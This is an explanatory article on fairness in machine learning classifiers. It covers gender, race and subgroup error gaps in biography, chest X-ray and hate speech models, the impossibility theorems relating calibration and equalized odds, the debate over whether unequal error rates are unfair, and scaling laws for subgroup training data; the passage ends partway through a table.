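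In a study of 120,000 biographies, classifiers recognized female physicians more often than male ones. This surprised the researchers, because 49.5% of the physicians are women, which is nearly an even split. But women are only 46% of the people in the dataset, so a woman in it is about 15% more likely than a man to be a physician. The gap is in the direction that this correlation predicts, though the correlation is weak and may not be the main cause.

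Recent work often skips fine-tuning and prompts a language model for the occupation directly, so any association with gender must come from the model's earlier training. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) tested four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. For each occupation, they took 270 biographies, half about women and half about men, removed the pronouns, and inserted each of 470 first names into every one. This produced more than 3.5 million prompts per model.

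Because the biographies were identical, only the name could cause a difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of women among people with a given name correlated with the true-positive rate at 0.68 for dietitians, who are mostly women, and at −0.55 for pastors, who are mostly men. This pattern did not appear in every occupation. One biography described a writer of religious books for sports fans. The model labeled the writer a pastor when the name was Luis or Logan, but a journalist when it was Alejandra or Khadijah.

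*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) also prompted Llama-3.1, on a reduced version of the dataset. Accuracy was 76.4% for women and 69.2% for men. The overall gap in true-positive rates was 6 points, but the root-mean-square gap across occupations was 28.5 points. Large gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the overall figure. Some of the 28.5 points may be noise, because a reduced dataset has few women or few men in the most skewed occupations, and random differences don't cancel once they are squared.

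### What the headline correlation leaves out

A correlation coefficient measures how closely the gaps follow the share of women, but not their size. It would stay the same if every gap shrank by half, so Orgad and colleagues also report the sum of the absolute gaps.

The size of the gap also depends on which error rate is used. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, trained RoBERTa once on the original data and tested it on three versions of the test set. They balanced two of these to have equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, one by repeating biographies and the other by discarding some. Precision is the share of people labeled with an occupation who have it.

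| Correlation of the share of women with the gap in | Original test set | Balanced by repeating | Balanced by discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| False-positive rate | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Precision | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |

The correlation for precision changes sign across the columns, even though the classifier is the same in all of them. In the original data, most nurses are women, so a woman whom the classifier labels a nurse usually is one. With equal numbers of male and female nurses, the classifier's tendency to label too many women as nurses lowers precision for women. The result for true-positive rates hardly changes, as in the X-ray example. The absolute gaps in true-positive rate add up to 2.35 on the original test set, or an average of 8.4 points per occupation.

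Precision also explains an odd result from Jourdan and colleagues. When they made all gendered words the same, the classifiers labeled more women as surgeons and physicians. For surgeons, this narrowed the gap in true-positive rates but widened the gap in precision. For physicians, where both gaps had favored women, it widened the true-positive gap and narrowed the precision gap.

Some measures compare a classifier's predictions for each group rather than its errors. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* compares the occupations that 16 small language models predict for men and for women. By this measure, even a perfect classifier would have a gap, because the men and women in the dataset have different occupations. One model with 1.7 billion parameters had a smaller gap than one with 0.5 billion (13% against 28%), but it was also less accurate (29% against 47%).

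### Chest X-rays: a weaker relation

Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) applied the design to medicine in *CheXclusion*. They fine-tuned DenseNet-121, an image network pre-trained on ordinary photographs, to predict 14 labels from chest X-rays. They used three public datasets, including MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and a combination of all three. In MIMIC-CXR, the true-positive rates of the best and worst subgroups differed on average by 7 points for sex, 10 for insurance type, 23 for race and 25 for age.

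The researchers then asked whether a subgroup's true-positive rate was higher for findings where it made up a larger share of the patients. Most of the 33 correlations were positive, but only six were statistically significant. Five of the six were for age bands, one was for the race category "Other", and none was for sex.

This is weaker evidence against a dose-response relation than it looks. Each correlation was calculated from at most 14 labels, and the researchers used a strict significance threshold because they ran 33 tests. With 14 labels, a correlation had to exceed about 0.76 to count as significant, so the correlations of 0.71 to 0.74 from the biographies without pronouns would not have qualified.

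*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that diseases in CheXpert were about equally common in men and women but more common in older patients, and that their frequency differed considerably between races. The gap in area under the precision-recall curve was 1.6 points for sex, 4.1 for age and 8.7 for race, so it was smallest for the attribute least correlated with disease. But this measure tends to be higher in subgroups where disease is more common, so some of this pattern could arise without any difference in error rates.

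A stronger correlation between patients' sex and a diagnosis can make a network use sex to predict the diagnosis. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) introduced a correlation between sex and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in training images from CheXpert. Most methods for preventing shortcuts outperformed ordinary training on test images in which the correlation was absent or reversed. Correlations between diagnosis and treatment can be strong even when researchers don't introduce them. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes earlier work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, in which a network's score for ranking images by the likelihood of a collapsed lung was 0.94 with a drain visible but 0.77 without one, when patients may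 still need treatment.

### Unequal thresholds inside one hospital

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent account of the errors. They trained 117 logistic regression classifiers on the frozen features of nine public image networks, one for each pairing of a network with one of 13 findings. Each classifier used one threshold for all patients, chosen to detect 80% of positive validation images.

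They measured false-positive rates and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than one without it, and it does not depend on a threshold. The table shows differences between the best and worst race groups in the two hospitals that recorded race.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers with a significant difference in false-positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
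| Median difference in false-positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |
| Classifiers with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |

The groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median false-positive rate was 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for White patients. The classifiers detected 50% of findings in the first group and 70% in the second. A lower base rate produces the same pattern in the simple correlation model. However, the study did not test whether larger differences in base rates went with larger gaps, and the researchers say their tests do not identify the cause.

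Several other explanations are possible:

- **Hospital, age and type of image.** Across all hospitals together, the median race difference in false-positive rates was 21 points, much more than within either hospital. The average difference stayed significant in 88 classifiers after the researchers also compared only patients of similar age with the same X-ray view. Insurance was different. Its gap was significant in 116 classifiers within hospitals, but in only 18 once age was held fixed.
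- **Labels.** If doctors or labeling software miss a disease more often in one group, the classifier can learn to do the same. *From Detection to Mitigation* considers label noise an unlikely main cause, because radiologists' disagreement was generally low and similar across subgroups. But radiologists can agree and still share a systematic error. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, simulated such errors in breast X-rays. In one case, the affected subgroup's true-positive rate was 90% when correct validation labels set the threshold and 52% when biased labels did.
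- **Differences in the images themselves.** *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that sex gaps in earlier studies persisted after training on equal numbers of men and women. Researchers had tested and dismissed breast shadows as the reason, but other anatomical differences and shortcuts remained possible.

The similar AUROCs suggest that the finding is about equally hard to detect in each race group. But in MIMIC-CXR, the median difference was 0.060 and a difference typically had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant, so sizable differences could have gone unnoticed.

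The gaps were almost the same with features from an untrained network with random weights, so pre-training is not necessary to produce them. A correlation in the labeled data could still have caused them, because every classifier learned its last layer from the same pooled images.

### Toxic comments and hate speech

In text moderation, the attribute is often the group that a comment mentions, and it can correlate strongly with the label. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a dataset of comments with human labels, 47% of all examples are toxic, compared with 75% of those about Black people and 33% of those about Native Americans. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat a group's name as evidence of toxicity.

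The early results fit this account but do not separate the correlation's effect from other causes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in common datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive as other tweets. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to label it offensive, so some of the correlation came from how people labeled the data. The higher flagging rates also include both false alarms and correct detections.

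*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that the ratio of false positives ranged from 0.03 for posts mentioning "Buddhist" to 1.00 for posts mentioning "bisexual". Errors were less common for groups that a language model associated with warmth and competence. But posts about different groups also differ in ways besides the group's name, and some may be harder to classify.

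In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) removed this difference by filling 421 sentence templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, with each of seven group names in turn. Label and group were therefore independent in the test set, and sentences from the same template differed only in the group named. Four current language models classified the sentences, each with a balanced accuracy above 95% on the full benchmark.

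Most differences in false alarms disappeared. In the full benchmark, they had come largely from reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark includes for only some groups. Some differences in missed hate speech remained, the largest for women. The model Hy4 Preview missed 9% of the hateful templates (30 of 325) when they were about women, compared with an average of about 1% for the other groups. The gap for women was 4.4 percentage points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash. Hy4's miss rate was also 2.9 points higher for hateful statements about immigrants than for the same statements about other groups.

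In 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed, its explanation described the statement about women as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, even though Hy4 recognized the same words elsewhere as an attack on a protected group. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Still, a misunderstanding of the task is unlikely, because adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

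These misses could come from a correlation in the models' training data, if hostile statements about women rarely carried the label "hate speech" there. Testing this would require the training data. Such correlations are easier to study in fine-tuned classifiers. Chen, Ji and Evans fine-tuned BERT on Civil Comments, a large public collection of comments. The model detected toxic comments about women 2.8 points less often than those about men, and its false alarm rate was also 1.3 points lower for comments about women. A lower base rate of toxicity among comments about women would produce this pattern. Yet changing the gendered words from male to female made the model 2.3 points more likely to detect toxicity. The observed gap must therefore come from other differences between the comments, which outweighed the effect of the gendered words.

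### How far the dose-response relation holds

Gaps follow the correlation most closely in occupation classification, where the share of women ranges from almost none to almost all and the text reveals gender even without pronouns. The relation is much less clear for chest X-rays, because sex correlates only weakly with most findings and differences in anatomy, labels or image type can easily hide the correlation's effect. In hate speech detection, studies have found unequal errors and unequal base rates, but have not shown that errors become more unequal as base rates do.

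Even for occupations, the share of women does not isolate the effect of correlation, because a low share also tends to mean few examples of women. Only about 136 of the 1,406 rappers in the dataset are women, so a classifier might recognize them poorly for lack of examples. When Orgad and colleagues discarded biographies until every occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the correlation between the gap and the original share of women fell from 0.76 to 0.32. This is good evidence that the make-up of the training data causes much of the pattern. It does not show whether the cause is the correlation or the lack of examples, because discarding men's biographies from an occupation such as rapper removes both the correlation and the difference in numbers between men and women.

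## Can error rates be equal when the label is more common in one subgroup?

Yes, but the share of positive predictions that are correct then differs between subgroups. In the simple Gaussian model, a classifier that ignored the attribute had the same error rate, 15.9%, in every cell. With base rates of 80% in one subgroup and 20% in the other, its positive predictions would be right 95% of the time in the first and 57% of the time in the second.

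Several theorems from 2016 and 2017 show that such trade-offs are unavoidable when base rates differ, that is, whenever attribute and label are correlated.

### How the base rate constrains the error rates

In a subgroup of n people with base rate p, a classifier makes n × p × TPR correct positive predictions and raises n × (1 − p) × FPR false alarms, where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fixes the ratio between the two:

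(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = (1 − precision) / precision.

Solving for the false-positive rate gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain the COMPAS dispute:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR.

The table applies it to two subgroups of 1,000 people, with a precision and a true-positive rate of 0.8 in both.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
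|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 500 | 300 |
| Correct positive predictions | 400 | 240 |
| False positives | 100 | 60 |
| Truly negative | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

Precision is the same in both subgroups, but a truly negative person is more than twice as likely to receive a positive prediction in the first subgroup (20%) as in the second (8.6%). Equalizing these false-positive rates would make either precision or recall unequal. Raising the second subgroup's rate to 20% lowers its precision to 63%. Lowering the first subgroup's rate to 8.6% at the same precision reduces its recall from 80% to 34%. All three measures can be equal only if the classifier makes no false-positive predictions.

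In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested within two years. Precision was similar, at 63% and 59% by ProPublica's counts, so the error rates had to differ. The identity does not determine the exact gaps, since a classifier can trade one type of error for the other. But Chouldechova calculated that, with precision at 59% for both groups, lowering the false-positive rate for Black defendants to the white level would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, compared with the 28% that COMPAS missed.

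If the error rates are held equal instead, the same prediction is more reliable for one subgroup than for the other. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example in which half of the women and two thirds of the men on parole fail, and the false positive and false negative rates are both 40% for each sex. Predictions of failure are wrong for 40% of the women who receive them and 25% of the men. Predictions of success are wrong for 40% of the women and 57% of the men.

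### The conflict with calibration

Many classifiers output a score between 0 and 1 that people read as a probability. The score is calibrated within subgroups if, in each subgroup, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are positive, and likewise for every other score. Without this, a doctor would need to know which scanner took the image to interpret a score of 0.7.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers a version of equalized odds for scores. It requires the average score of truly positive people to be the same in both subgroups, and likewise for truly negative people. The paper proves that a score can meet both conditions and also be calibrated only if the subgroups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, with a score of 1 for every positive and 0 for every negative.

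The proof takes a few lines in the form given by Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*. Let s₁ be the average score of the positives in a subgroup and s₀ that of the negatives. Calibration makes the subgroup's overall average equal to its base rate, so

p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀ = p, or s₀ = p/(1 − p) × (1 − s₁).

Suppose a classifier's average score in each subgroup equals the subgroup's base rate p, so that p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀ = p, where s₁ and s₀ are the average scores of positives and negatives. If p differs between two subgroups, s₁ and s₀ can be the same in both only when s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0. For example, if s₁ is 0.8 in both subgroups, s₀ must be 0.2 where the base rate is 0.5 and about 0.086 where it is 0.3.

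Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score that nearly meets all three conditions must come close to one of the two exceptions. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. With equal base rates, giving everyone the base rate as their score would meet all three but be useless. A more informative score may still work better in one subgroup.

In the simple Gaussian model, calibration conflicts with equal error rates. The ideal classifier is calibrated because its score is the true probability given the core feature and the attribute, but its error rates differ between subgroups. A score that uses only the core feature gives equal error rates but is not calibrated within each subgroup. At x = 0, this score is 0.5 for everyone, but when p = 0.8, the true probability is 80% in one subgroup and 20% in the other.

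Replacing calibration with a weaker criterion does not necessarily remove the conflict with equalized odds. One such criterion, base rate tracking, requires only that the subgroups' average scores differ by as much as their base rates do. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that it also conflicts with equalized odds. When the average score for positives (s₁) and the average score for negatives (s₀) are the same in both subgroups, the subgroups' overall averages differ by (s₁ − s₀) times the difference in base rates, which is too little unless prediction is perfect. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) have since proposed a weaker criterion, Spanning, which every calibrated score meets and which is compatible with equalized odds.

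### Equalizing error rates after training

Hardt and colleagues showed how to reach equalized odds without retraining. Their method uses labeled data to choose a decision rule for each subgroup, and it requires each person's subgroup as an input at prediction time.

Moving the threshold from high to low traces out a subgroup's ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. Equalized odds requires both subgroups to be at the same point on this plot. Where their curves meet, setting a separate threshold for each subgroup can achieve this. In the simple Gaussian model the two curves are identical, so moving both thresholds back to x = 0 equalizes the error rates, but the average error is higher because the classifier then ignores the attribute.

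If one subgroup's curve lies below the other's, the method lowers performance in the better-predicted subgroup by randomizing some of its predictions. It sets two thresholds for that subgroup and predicts positive above both, negative below both, and positive with a fixed probability in between.

Randomization also works when only the yes-or-no predictions are available. For the hypothetical X-ray classifier, it would change a random 28% of the "disease" predictions for the portable scanner to "no disease", and a random 28% of the "no disease" predictions for the fixed scanner to "disease". Every error rate would then be 28.8%. Worst-group accuracy would rise from 60% to 71.2%, but average accuracy would fall from 91.2% to 71.2%. If both types of error are equally bad, this is the best solution available from the yes-or-no predictions alone, though using the scores behind them would usually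 allow a better one.

Hardt and colleagues measured the cost using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the attribute. They assumed a loan was profitable if the applicant had more than an 82% chance of not defaulting. One rule they compared, equal opportunity, requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
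|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity costs the lender less than equalized odds because it lets the lender benefit from more accurate scores in some groups. Under equalized odds, the lender has to predict as poorly for everyone as for the group whose scores are least informative.

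Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting the ideal score in this way gives the best possible classifier with equalized odds, and that a score close to the ideal gives a classifier close to the best. This guarantees little for a fine-tuned network that has learned to recognize the background instead of the bird, because its score may be far from ideal.

Randomization also means that two people with the same score and subgroup can receive different predictions. Even without randomization, a tiny difference in score can change the prediction near a threshold. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) shows that such abrupt changes conflict with the principle of treating similar individuals alike.

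### Keeping calibration as well

Pleiss and colleagues showed that, outside the two exceptions, calibrated scores can meet at most one condition of equalized odds, such as equal average scores among the negatives. If neither subgroup's score can be improved, the best way to meet that condition is to make the better score worse, by replacing the scores of a random share of that subgroup with the subgroup's base rate.

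In the earlier example, negatives had an average score of 0.2 in one subgroup and 0.086 in the other. Raising the second figure to 0.2 requires replacing the individual scores of 53% of that subgroup with 0.3, which lowers the average score of its positives from 0.80 to 0.53. This method could not equalize the scores in COMPAS. Even if every white defendant were given their group's average score, those who were not rearrested would still score lower on average than Black defendants who were not rearrested.

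Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid the conflict between calibration and equal error rates by requiring calibration of the score but equal error rates only of the final decision. For example, a classifier might have a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both subgroups, whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. If each person's score is the actual share of positives among people in their subgroup with the same prediction, the scores are calibrated and the classifier's predictions still have equal error rates.

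| Score | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Predicted negative | 0.20 | 0.10 |

These scores are calibrated, and a shared cutoff of 0.5 reproduces the original predictions, so the error rates remain equal. The method works whenever the cutoff lies between the two scores in each subgroup. Reich and Vijaykumar used a more refined version to remove the error-rate gaps from COMPAS classifications while keeping the scores calibrated.

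Kleinberg's theorem still holds, because the average score of the positives is 0.68 in one subgroup and 0.52 in the other. Precision also remains unequal. A doctor might want to know how risk differs among people with the same prediction, but the scores in this example discard all of those differences.

### Are unequal error rates unfair?

The theorems show that some criterion has to fail, but they don't show which failures matter. One argument for equalized odds is that people with the same true outcome should face the same chance of error. If two healthy patients face different chances of a false alarm because of their subgroup, the one with the higher chance seems to have reason to complain. Equalized odds also never penalizes accuracy itself, because a perfect classifier satisfies it whatever the base rates. Hardt and colleagues add that it creates an incentive to improve predictions,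 because it shifts the burden of uncertainty from the people in a poorly predicted group to the institution making the decisions, which can pay for better data.

Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the average extra penalty for people who do not reoffend differs between groups by that penalty times the gap in false-positive rates. At the COMPAS rates, a one-year penalty would give Black defendants who were not rearrested an average of about 2.6 months more than white defendants who were not rearrested. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap in false-positive rates. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and charge severity, the odds of a false high-risk label were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants.

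Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object that error rates depend on where a group's risks lie relative to the threshold, a problem known as infra-marginality. Suppose everyone has a risk of either 80% or 20%, and the classifier estimates each person's risk exactly and predicts positive when it is above 50%.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
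| Share with 80% risk | 50% | 17% |
| Share with 20% risk | 50% | 83% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 4.8% |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 44% |

The classifier gives the same prediction to people with the same risk. The error rates differ because a larger share of one subgroup is at high risk. Equalizing the error rates would require giving different predictions to people with the same risk.

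Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone. The estimate may use the protected attribute. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel do not consider calibration enough for fairness, though. If a bank scored applicants only by neighborhood and ignored their income, its scores might be calibrated even as it denied loans to creditworthy people in poorer areas.

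Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues on philosophical grounds against requiring equal false-positive rates. In his example, a teacher grades two sections of a course. In the first, 20 students deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 students in the first section and 4 in the second, out of 10 and 20 Bs respectively, so 20% of the Bs in each section are wrong. But among students who deserve an A, the false-B rate is 10% (2 of 20) in the first section and 40% (4 of 10) in the second. According to Long, a wronged student in the second section has no reason to wish to have been in the first, because a B is equally likely to be wrong in either. He argues that if nobody has a reason to prefer the other group, the gap is not unfair to either group.

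In his other main argument, Long supposes that a high COMPAS score brought a cash benefit instead of detention. Equalizing the false-positive rates would then mean setting a higher bar for Black defendants. He accepts, however, that false-positive rates can matter indirectly, for instance if many needless detentions in one community compound the harm. The threshold should then reflect that harm, regardless of the base rates.

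The grading argument depends on why the false-B rates differ. If the teacher grades without regard to section, deserving papers in the second section must look more like B papers, and moving a student would change nothing. But if the teacher marks down a borderline paper because the student is in the weaker section, the same paper would have a better chance in the other section, so the student would have a reason to prefer that section.

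Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios that differ in much the same way. One is the simple Gaussian model with m = 1 and p = 0.88. Its best classifier uses the attribute directly and has a false positive rate of 50% in one subgroup and 2.3% in the other. In the second scenario, a feature such as wealth differs between the subgroups and alone determines the chance of repaying a loan. The best classifier uses only that feature, so changing an applicant's subgroup but not their wealth would not change the prediction. The label, the attribute and the scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so no comparison of error rates or calibration can distinguish them. Long's argument is convincing for the wealth scenario but much less so for the Gaussian one, which resembles a spurious correlation. He treats which features a classifier may use as a separate question.

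In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) examines eleven statistical criteria and argues that none, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness. His example involves predicting coin flips when the bias of each person's coin is known. In one room, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%. In another room, the figures are 60% and 40%. Predicting heads for every coin with a bias above one half treats people in both rooms fairly. Yet the false-positive rate is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second, even though both rooms have a base rate of 50%.

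A paper summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that the coin example does not carry over to most automated decision systems now in use, and that the rejected criteria may even be necessary for some of them. One important difference is that a fine-tuned network has to estimate each risk, and its estimates may be worse for one subgroup. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* disputes the special status of calibration. People do not usually think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it lacks calibration, so the chapter argues that correcting unequal false-positive rates afterward should remain an option.

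Equalized odds can also miss unfairness because it takes the true label as given. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* points out that it may therefore overlook cases in which the protected attribute itself causes people to be more or less qualified. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts the whole approach because the statistical properties of algorithms are only loosely connected to what happens to people. The cash-benefit example partly supports him, since the same gap can harm a group in one use and help it in another.

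### Will the correlation persist in use?

The two sides disagree much less if the correlation comes from how someone collected the data. Suppose a hospital took most of its diseased training images from the portable scanner, but disease is equally common on both scanners in practice. In the simple model with p = 0.8, an ambiguous portable image would receive a score of 0.8 when the true probability was 0.5. The score is calibrated on the training data but badly miscalibrated in use. Corbett-Davies and Goel want accurate risk estimates and therefore representative training data, while supporters of equalized odds want to close the error-rate gap, so both have reason to remove the correlation's influence, for example by joint balancing. The impossibility theorems don't rule out meeting both goals because the base rates are equal in use.

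Biased labels are a harder kind of artefact, because they also corrupt the test data. Suppose 30% of each subgroup is truly positive, but the records wrongly mark 20% of one subgroup's negatives as positive. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the records would appear to be calibrated and satisfy equalized odds, but its real false-positive rate would be 20% in that subgroup and zero in the other.

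Many people whom arrest data record as not reoffending may not have been caught. Chouldechova cites figures showing that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If reoffenders in one group go uncaught more often, both error rates and calibration can mislead. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting an outcome less prone to bias, such as arrest for a violent offense. Long would correct the scores for the difference between arrest and reoffending, but would not equalize false-positive rates for their own sake. Hardt and colleagues also call for a reliable label, since their criterion depends on it.

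Fairness constraints may still help if better labels are unavailable. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) studies constraints that raise a disadvantaged group's selection rate, such as its loan approval rate. If an institution systematically underestimates that group's scores, the constraints benefit the group in a wider range of cases.

Supporters of a single risk threshold and supporters of equalized odds disagree when the labels are sound and the base rates will still differ in use. For example, portable scanners may continue to serve sicker patients. Supporters of a single threshold would let the classifier use that difference, and would set different thresholds only if errors did more harm in one subgroup. Supporters of equalized odds would set thresholds that give healthy patients the same chance of a false alarm on either scanner and ill patients the same chance of detection.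 They would accept more errors overall until better images or tests reduced them.

The training data cannot show which of these cases applies. Determining that requires knowing how people selected and labeled the examples, and estimating the base rates where the classifier will be used.

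## Does more fine-tuning data from a subgroup help that subgroup?

When a classifier does badly on a subgroup, fine-tuning on more examples from that subgroup sometimes works well. In other cases, a network fine-tuned on no examples from a subgroup does as well on it as a network fine-tuned only on that subgroup. The attribute-label correlation only partly predicts whether more data will help. How differently the pre-trained network represents the two subgroups seems to be a better predictor, although the evidence for this has weaknesses.

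### Changing the share leaves the correlation in place

Suppose the hospital in the X-ray example still uses 1,000 images but randomly selects 800 from the portable scanner and 200 from the fixed one. The table compares this split with the original even split and with joint balancing.

| | Even split | 80% portable | Joint balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable, disease | 400 | 640 | 250 |
| Portable, no disease | 100 | 160 | 250 |
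| Fixed, disease | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Fixed, no disease | 400 | 160 | 250 |
| Base rates (portable, fixed) | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% | 50%, 50% |
| Difference in base rates | 60 points | 60 points | 0 points |
| Disease in the whole set | 50% | 68% | 50% |

Changing the subgroup's share from 50% to 80% doesn't change either base rate, so they still differ by 60 points. Normalized mutual information falls from 0.28 to about 0.22, but only because it also depends on subgroup sizes. Joint balancing removes the correlation, but *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) shows that it can still fail to meet the fairness goal.

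A subgroup's share of the fine-tuning data affects how many examples the network can learn from in each subgroup and the mix of labels in the whole set. In the simple Gaussian model, neither matters if the attribute is visible and data are unlimited, because the best threshold for each subgroup depends only on that subgroup's base rate.

If the classifier has no information about the attribute, it relies on the base rate of the whole set. Raising that rate from 50% to 68% moves the best threshold from 0 to −0.38 when m = 1. On both scanners, the false-negative rate falls from 15.9% to 8.4% and the false-positive rate rises from 15.9% to 26.7%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples, falls by less than two points. Reporting only balanced accuracy can therefore hide a large shift from one type of error to the other.

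When a subgroup makes up 0% or 100% of the fine-tuning set, the set contains only one subgroup and so has no correlation between attribute and label. The network may still have learned one during pre-training.

### A scaling law for subgroup data

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for a subgroup's expected loss:

loss ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ.

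Here n_g is the number of training examples from the subgroup and n is the total number. The other quantities are constants that researchers estimate from repeated training runs, and they can differ between subgroups.

| Term | Part of the loss it describes | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| σ² n_g^(−p) | What the network can learn only from this subgroup | More examples of the subgroup |
| τ² n^(−q) | What it can learn from any example | More examples of any kind |
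| δ | What would remain with unlimited data | Better inputs, labels or models |

Chen and colleagues' learning curve, αn^(−β) + δ, has no separate term for data from other subgroups. Linear regression shows why such a term is useful. Suppose two subgroups have the same slopes but different intercepts. With d inputs, noise of variance s², and n examples, n_g of them from a given subgroup, the expected squared error in that subgroup is about s²(1 + 1/n_g + d/n). Every example helps estimate the slopes, but only the subgroup's own examples help estimate its intercept. With 50 inputs and 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them from the subgroup, uncertainty about the slopes adds 0.5% to the error and uncertainty about the intercept adds 0.1%, so more examples from the subgroup would help very little.

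When the fine-tuning set has a fixed size, changing how many examples come from each subgroup affects only the first term. Adding examples from a subgroup has diminishing returns. If p = 1, going from 100 to 200 examples halves that term, and halving it again takes another 200.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets. In one, a fine-tuned ResNet-18 classified photographs by whether their subject moves by air or by land. The subgroups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). For animals, p was 0.47, so ten times as many animal photographs would cut the first term by 66%. The second term was almost zero, so vehicle photographs barely helped the model classify animals.

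In census data with high income as the label, p was 0.018 for women. Including data from ten times as many women would cut the first term by only 4%.

The two datasets also differ in how strongly the subgroup attribute correlates with the label. In the photographs, exactly half of each subgroup moves by air, so attribute and label are independent. In the census data, high incomes are much more common among men. A subgroup's own data mattered greatly in the photographs, where there was no correlation, and hardly at all in the census data, where the correlation was substantial. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the correlation, because the census classifier was a random forest and not a neural network. But the photograph results show that a subgroup can need its own data even when attribute and label are independent.

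The fitted constants are too unstable to rely on when choosing how to split a dataset between subgroups. In one test, Rolf and colleagues used pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews, half history and half fantasy, to choose the split for a new set of 40,000 that would minimize the larger of the two genres' losses. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of history reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%, and the best share in hindsight was 7%.

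### Which split is best for the whole population?

Under the scaling law, it is usually inefficient to give a small subgroup few training examples, even though the subgroup contributes little to the average loss.

Let γ_g be a subgroup's share of the population and α_g its share of the training set. If p is the same for all subgroups and n is fixed, the only part of the average loss that depends on the split is

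Σ γ_g σ_g² (α_g n)^(−p).

At the best split, moving one example from one subgroup to another brings no gain. The derivative with respect to α_g, which is proportional to γ_g σ_g² α_g^(−p−1), must therefore be equal for all subgroups. Solving for the shares gives

α_g proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)).

With prevalences of 90% and 10%, equal values of σ and p = 1, the shares are in the ratio √0.9 to √0.1, or 3 to 1, so the best training set is 75% from the larger subgroup and 25% from the smaller one. The table gives the first term of the loss in units of σ²/n.

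| Share of the smaller subgroup | Larger subgroup | Smaller subgroup | Population average |
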